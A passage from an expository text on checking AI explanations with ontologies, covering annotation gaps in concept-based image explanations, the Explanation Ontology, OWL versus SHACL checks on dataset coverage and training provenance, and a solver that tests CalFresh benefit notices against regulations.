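All of these methods depend on the link between the input and the concepts. In another experiment, Sarker and colleagues compared eight photographs of markets with twelve of warehouses and workrooms. The search returned ∃contains.SentientAgent, meaning that somebody is in the picture. But one of the warehouse photographs shows a man driving a forklift, who was missing from the annotations. Including him would reduce the coverage from 1 to 19/20, or 0.95, and another expression might then have scored higher.

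Missing annotations can also hide the right answer. Suppose each of 20 positive photographs contains a truck, and annotators have a 10 per cent chance of missing each truck. The chance that they record all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. In the other cases, an expression that fits by accident could rank above the correct one.

Matching names to classes introduces further errors. Dalal and colleagues accept only identical spellings, which prevents "door" from being matched to "floor" but does not prevent a word from being matched to the wrong meaning. One of their unconfirmed labels was "pillar, stretcher". A stretcher can be a bar between the legs of a chair or a bed for carrying an injured person, and an image search may return the wrong kind. A label may therefore be unconfirmed because it was wrong for the neuron or because the new pictures were unsuitable. An engineer can estimate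 how common such errors are by checking a random sample of the matches by hand.

The ontology may also lack a concept or classify it unexpectedly. DL-Learner produced the explanation that a warehouse contains "neither furniture nor industrial supply" to distinguish warehouses from workrooms. Sarker and colleagues explain that furniture alone wasn't enough because SUMO doesn't class shelves as furniture. Using a different ontology could have produced a different explanation of the same photographs.

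The worst gaps for verification are in the coverage of shortcuts. People who annotate photographs list objects such as doors and trucks, but have little reason to list a watermark, the padding at the border or a blurred background. An ontology with 2 million classes doesn't help, because a photograph is linked to it only through its recorded objects. The search would return whichever recorded object appeared with the shortcut. With CLIP, a user could add "watermark" to the list of concepts without annotating anything, but would have to think of it first, as with TCAV.

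### Mountains and lakes

Even with perfect annotations, an expression that separates two groups doesn't show why the model treats them differently. When Sarker and colleagues compared four photographs of mountains with the twelve of warehouses and workrooms, the search returned ∃contains.BodyOfWater. All four mountains had a river or a lake nearby. The researchers point out that someone who saw this explanation could anticipate mistakes, since water doesn't always indicate a mountain.

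This result is a useful check on the training data, and the ontology adds to it by grouping objects that the annotations label separately. Suppose two of the photographs show a lake and the other two a river. "Lake" and "river" then each have a coverage of (2 + 12)/16, or 0.875, while "body of water" has a coverage of 1. An inspector who looked only at single objects might miss the pattern. The check needs no attribution map or trained model.

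It doesn't show that a network trained on these photographs would rely on water. The network might recognise the mountains, or it might recognise the sky, which the search would find only if somebody had recorded it. The new pictures that Dalal and colleagues collected leave the same uncertainty. Pictures of crosswalks usually also show roads, and the researchers suspect that other parts of the road activated neuron 1 in some pictures without a crosswalk.

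To settle the question, an inspector has to change one thing at a time and see whether the prediction changes, for example by removing the lake from a mountain photograph or adding one to a photograph of a plain. The inspector can use the class expression to choose which edits to try and the ontology to find more. If a network reacts to lakes, the inspector can look up other bodies of water and test rivers, ponds and the sea.

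## Machine-readable records of data, model and training

Ontologies can also describe how someone built a model and explained its outputs, using concepts such as datasets, training runs and explanations. Software can search such a description for gaps and contradictions without attribution scores, but it can use only what somebody recorded.

### The Explanation Ontology

Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation Ontology*, designed a vocabulary for people who build AI systems and have to decide which kinds of explanation to offer. They drew on a literature review and a session with three diabetes specialists. One of their examples is a clinician who asks why a system prefers one drug to another:

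| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What the user asks | Why Drug B over Drug A? |
| Explanation | The answer | Guidelines recommend Drug B for this patient |
| System recommendation | An output of the AI system | Drug A is not sufficient |
| Knowledge | Information behind the output | The patient has hyperglycaemia |
| AI task | The kind of reasoning involved | Deduction |
| AI method | The algorithm that performs the task | An expert system, for instance |

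Relations connect the classes. The explanation "is based on" recommendations and knowledge, and each recommendation "used" some piece of knowledge. The "used" relation comes from PROV-O, a standard web vocabulary for provenance (the record of where something came from).

The 2020 version defines nine types of explanation and gives each a condition in OWL, so that a reasoner can sort explanations into types automatically. In simplified form, the condition for a contextual explanation is

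$$\exists\text{basedOn.Recommendation} \sqcap \exists\text{basedOn.}\big(\text{ContextualKnowledge} \sqcap \exists\text{about.}(\text{Situation} \sqcup \text{ObjectRecord})\big)$$

An object record describes the thing a recommendation is about, such as a patient or a dish. If a system recommends cauliflower soup and its explanation refers to the season, the reasoner can classify the explanation as contextual.

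The soup example comes from a larger second version of the ontology, which Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues published under the same main title. It has fifteen types of explanation. In *An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems*, Chari (2024) counts 1,707 classes in this version, of which 135 are new and the rest come from other ontologies.

The evaluation of the first version consists of five competency questions, which an ontology should be able to answer. One is which models can generate a trace-based explanation (a list of the steps behind a result), and the answer is knowledge-based systems and decision trees. The second version adds questions about its example applications, and its designers report how long each query is and whether it needs a reasoner. The same people wrote the ontology and the questions, so correct answers mainly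 show that the ontology contains what they meant to include.

### Conditions that any dataset can meet

Some of the new types in the second version sound useful for verification:

| Type | Typical question | One of its conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Data | How did the data contribute to training? | The output comes from a method that had a dataset, or part of one, as input |
| Safety and performance | What steps did developers take to ensure reliability? | The system's design plans are available |
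| Fairness | Does this recommendation have a biased consequence? | The method has a statement of consequence |

All three conditions require only that something exist, whatever its quality. A model trained on five cases meets the first condition as easily as one trained on five million, and a false statement of consequence can still meet its condition.

In one application, software learned rules that predict people's medical expenses. The designers linked the output to the survey data behind it, and the reasoner classified the explanation as a data explanation. Chari suggests that such explanations can help people understand bias and coverage in a dataset. They might, but the classification depends only on the link, so a person would still have to read the rules and notice who was missing from the data.

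Attribution scores fit into the scheme in the same way. A rationale explanation can be based on a local explanation, such as the SHAP scores for one prediction. The high score for a suppressor variable would qualify as such a basis, and the ontology would not indicate that a doctor might misread it.

### Recording how someone evaluated an explanation

The original ontology has no way to record the results of testing an explanation. *A Semantic Framework for Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations in Link Prediction* (Balbi, Bindt and colleagues, February 2026) proposes an extension that adds one. Link prediction means predicting facts missing from a knowledge graph, such as a new use for an existing drug. The explanation is often a set of recorded facts, and one test of its faithfulness is to remove them and see whether the model still makes the prediction.

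The extension adds classes for an evaluation, its method, its measures, its result and the person or program that carried it out. It also distinguishes three aspects of an explanation. Functionally grounded aspects need no human participants, user-grounded aspects need real or simulated people, and application-grounded aspects involve experts doing real tasks.

This could help an inspector, because one of the suggested measures is recall, which is 1 minus the miss rate. A record could show that someone tested an attribution method on planted defects and what share it missed. But it could equally contain an excellent score on a deletion test, which can reward a method for highlighting a suppressor.

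As a proof of concept, Balbi and colleagues entered one evaluation method, LP-DIXIT, in the database. LP-DIXIT estimates how much an explanation improves a user's ability to predict the model's output, using a language model in place of a human user. They report that two queries retrieved LP-DIXIT correctly, but the database contained no other method that the queries could have returned by mistake.

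The printed queries also use two relations, "hasAspect" and "usesQuantitativeMeasure", that are missing from the paper's list, which has "addressesAspect" and "quantifiedBy" instead. If the published ontology follows the list, the queries would return no results and no error message, since a query for an unknown relation finds no matches.

### Why OWL doesn't report missing data

The extension includes a rule that every evaluation method produces at least one result:

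$$\text{EvaluationMethod} \sqsubseteq\; \geq\!1\ \text{producesResult.EvaluationResult}$$

If someone records a method but forgets the result, an OWL reasoner infers that the result exists but hasn't been entered yet. It reports no error, because missing information is treated as unknown under OWL's open-world assumption.

OWL treats many apparent mistakes as new information. In the drug example, Chari and colleagues attach the relation "used" to a recommendation, although PROV-O defines that relation for activities. A reasoner using PROV-O's definitions would infer that the recommendation is an activity.

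This behaviour is sensible for combining knowledge from many incomplete sources. If a hospital's records don't mention an allergy, for example, it would be dangerous to infer that the patient has none. But anyone who wants to know whether a dataset is complete needs the opposite assumption, that anything not recorded is absent.

### Counting cases of pneumonia

Suppose a hospital wants to train a network to tell bacterial, viral and fungal pneumonia apart on chest X-rays. The hospital's ontology lists all three kinds, and its dataset has 900 bacterial, 95 viral and 5 fungal cases. A network that called every fungal case bacterial could still classify 99.5 per cent of the cases correctly, so average accuracy would hardly reveal the problem. The hospital therefore requires at least 50 cases of each kind.

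In OWL, the requirement for fungal pneumonia would be

$$\text{TrainingSet} \sqsubseteq\; \geq\!50\ \text{contains.FungalCase}$$

Given five different fungal cases, the reasoner infers that the dataset contains at least 45 more unrecorded ones. In OWL, two names can refer to the same thing, so the reasoner can't even confirm that the 900 bacterial cases meet the requirement unless someone states that they are all different.

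The hospital could fix this by adding a statement that the dataset contains at most five fungal cases. That would contradict the requirement, so the reasoner would report an inconsistency. But someone would have to add such a limit for every category and update it whenever the data changed.

The Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL) is a web standard for this kind of check. A SHACL rule, called a shape, specifies which entries to check and what they must contain. Here the shape would apply to the dataset, follow the relation "contains" and require at least 50 entries of each class. The software counts the entries in its data and treats any class with fewer than 50 as a violation.

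| Kind | Cases | OWL reasoner | SHACL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial | 900 | No error | Passes |
| Viral | 95 | No error | Passes |
| Fungal | 5 | No error; infers at least 45 more cases | Violation |

A spreadsheet could do the same count, but the ontology helps in two ways. If doctors recorded three of the five cases as Aspergillus pneumonia and two as Pneumocystis pneumonia, software could use the hierarchy to count all five as fungal. And if the dataset had no fungal cases, a count of its labels would show only two kinds of pneumonia, while the ontology would still list fungal pneumonia. The ontology can't help find a missing kind, such as pneumonia caused by parasites, if it doesn't list that kind either.

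The check counts labels exactly but does not test whether they are correct. If annotators had wrongly marked 5 per cent of the 900 bacterial cases as fungal, the dataset would have 855 cases labelled bacterial, 95 viral and 50 fungal. It would pass even though 45 of the 50 cases labelled fungal were bacterial. It would also pass if the 50 fungal X-rays came from only five patients, unless the shape counted patients instead of images.

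The rule also doesn't show whether 50 cases are enough, because somebody chose that number. Fungal pneumonia might be so distinctive that 20 cases would be enough, or so varied that 500 would be too few. The hospital could find out by plotting a learning curve for fungal cases alone. A coverage rule is useful for finding neglected groups before training with little effort, but its threshold should come from an experiment like this.

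### Architecture, code version and data version

A provenance record can also describe the training run. In PROV-O, the run is an activity, the code and dataset are entities it used, and the trained model is an entity it generated. SHACL can require every model to have a recorded run, and every run to list its code version, data version and settings.

Software can then compare these entries with other information. For the pneumonia network, the checks might look like this:

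| Recorded entry | Compare with | Possible finding |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 architecture | Layers in the saved model | Someone saved or loaded the wrong model |
| Two output classes | Three kinds in the ontology | The network can't predict one of the kinds |
| Data version 3 | Approved version 4 | Training used labels that doctors later corrected |
| Code version 2.1 | List of known bugs | A bug scrambled some of the labels |

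The second row checks the model's structure, since a network with two outputs can't identify three diseases, however well it is trained. The record can't show that ResNet-50 is a good choice for chest X-rays. That requires comparing it with other architectures on held-out data.

A record makes the last two rows, on training and its data, easy to check. They are hard to check without one because an attribution map might look much the same whether the model was trained on version 3 of the data or version 4. The links also work in reverse, so if a programmer discovers a bug in version 2.1 of the code, one query can list every model trained with that version.

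People make mistakes when they fill in forms, so it is safer for the training software to write the record itself and store a hash of each file.

### True records that leave something out

A record can mislead even when every entry is true. Suppose the hospital's engineers train a network on data version 4, then continue training for an hour on 200 images from another hospital. The record correctly lists the architecture, data version 4 and the code version, but omits the second stage of training. SHACL reports no error because every required field has an entry, and it cannot detect an event for which nobody created a field.

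The engineers could add a statement that the run used no other data. The omission would then make that statement false, which might make people more careful, but software still couldn't detect that it was false.

Repeating the training from the record is a better test, because a missing stage would normally change the weights, but it would still miss some omissions. Suppose the engineers trained 40 networks, each with a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and kept the one that did best on 400 test images. If the networks' errors were independent, the best would score about 84 per cent by luck. Repeating that one run would give the same weights and the same score. Only a record of the other 39 runs, or a test on new images, would show that the score was too high.

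### Knowledge, reliance and trust

Someone who reads a provenance record also needs to know how much to trust it. Horsch, Chiacchiera and colleagues want to record this as *epistemic metadata*, which describes the knowledge status of data and models. Their 2024 position paper, *Exploration of core concepts required for mid- and domain-level ontology development*, comes from a working group that plans to recommend standards by June 2027.

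They start with a definition of reliance. If agent *A* relies on agent *B* about a subject *q*, then *A* acts as if this rule were true:

$$\Box_{\ell}\ \forall c\,\big((c \text{ is about } q \,\wedge\, B \text{ asserts } c) \rightarrow c\big)$$

In words, whatever *B* asserts about the subject is true. □ means "necessarily", and the level ℓ specifies how strictly the rule must hold, since *A* may tolerate some exceptions. *B* is reliable if the rule is true. *A*'s reliance is grounded if *A* knows the rule is true, and otherwise *A* is trusting *B*.

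An inspector who accepts the developer's record that a network used data version 4 is relying on the developer. If she has checked 300 of the developer's entries at random and found no errors, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent are wrong, so 1 per cent is a suitable value for ℓ. If she has checked none of them, she is trusting the developer. Horsch and colleagues hold that explanations can give someone good reason to trust, but they distinguish such trust from reliance based on knowledge. The distinction applies to attribution maps, since a plausible map may be a reason to trust a classifier but doesn't give its error rate.

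The vocabulary for this was still at an early stage when Horsch and colleagues wrote. They were splitting an older, unwieldy ontology into small modules, and only one, a classification of agents, was ready. They restricted the modules to a version of OWL based on the small description logic EL, which cannot express "at least 50". Even with every module ready, a coverage rule would therefore need a separate language such as SHACL.

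### Checking benefit notices against the law

An ontology can also contain requirements that an explanation must meet. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a system that checks the reasons people receive when an agency decides on their food benefits. They used CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme, which must send applicants a notice with the legal basis for each decision. The system works in four steps:

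1. Build a vocabulary of legal concepts, such as gross income and household size, from the programme's regulations.
2. Have a language model, OpenAI's o1, translate each regulation into a logical rule with a reference to its source.
3. Have o1 translate the reason in a notice into the same logical language, and add the outcome and the facts of the case.
4. Run a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and numerical statements can all be true together. If they can't, it returns a small set of conflicting rules.

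In one case, the agency ended the benefits of a man who lived alone because his income was too high. He earned 728.11 dollars a month and received 1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, 2,678.41 in total, against a limit of 2,082. The rule is

$$\text{income} > \text{limit} \;\rightarrow\; \neg\,\text{eligible}$$

The solver found no contradiction. When the researchers changed only the outcome, to "eligible", the solver found a contradiction and identified the correct regulation.

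They repeated this for 50 cases, testing each with its real outcome and with the outcome reversed. The results by category imply one false alarm among the 50 real notices and one miss among the 50 reversed ones, or 98 per cent accuracy, although the paper reports 97.7 per cent overall. The evaluation measures both kinds of error, but with only 50 cases of each kind, either error rate could plausibly be as high as 11 per cent.

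The system was less precise about which regulation the contradiction involved. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla report that the system consistently included the expected regulation among those it returned. If it did so in every income case, a score of 0.51 means only about a third of the regulations it returned for those cases were the expected ones.

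Reversing the outcome also produces an unusually obvious mistake, since few officials would approve an application because the applicant earns too much. A more worrying mistake is a refusal for excess income when the applicant earns only 1,000 dollars. The solver could miss this if it received only the conditional rule, the income, the limit and the refusal. The rule applies only to people above the limit, so it doesn't contradict a refusal below it. To find the contradiction, the system would also need a rule that makes people below the limit eligible, or the notice's claim that the income exceeds the limit, entered as a fact. The worked example doesn't make clear that the system has either.

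Missing facts cause a similar problem. If the file contains no income, the solver can assume any amount that makes the statements consistent, much as an OWL reasoner assumes that an unrecorded result exists. The result could also depend on which income limit is used. The hearing decision in this case lists a limit of 2,082 dollars and a lower one of 1,354 dollars for households without a special status. The man's income was above both, but an income of 1,700 dollars would exceed only the lower one.

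Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla claim that formal checks reveal violations even in explanations that seem reasonable to human readers. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because it included no human readers and they created all the contradictory cases themselves. They are more careful in interpreting a contradiction, which they take to show that the stated reason fails to justify the outcome under the encoded rules, though the decision itself may still be correct.

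A notice could also pass without reflecting how the agency reached its decision. If a model refused an applicant because of her postcode, and her income was also above the limit, a notice that mentioned only her income would pass. The system checks the notice the same way whether a neural network, a fixed set of rules or a caseworker made the decision, so it can't detect a fault in a model's structure, data or training.
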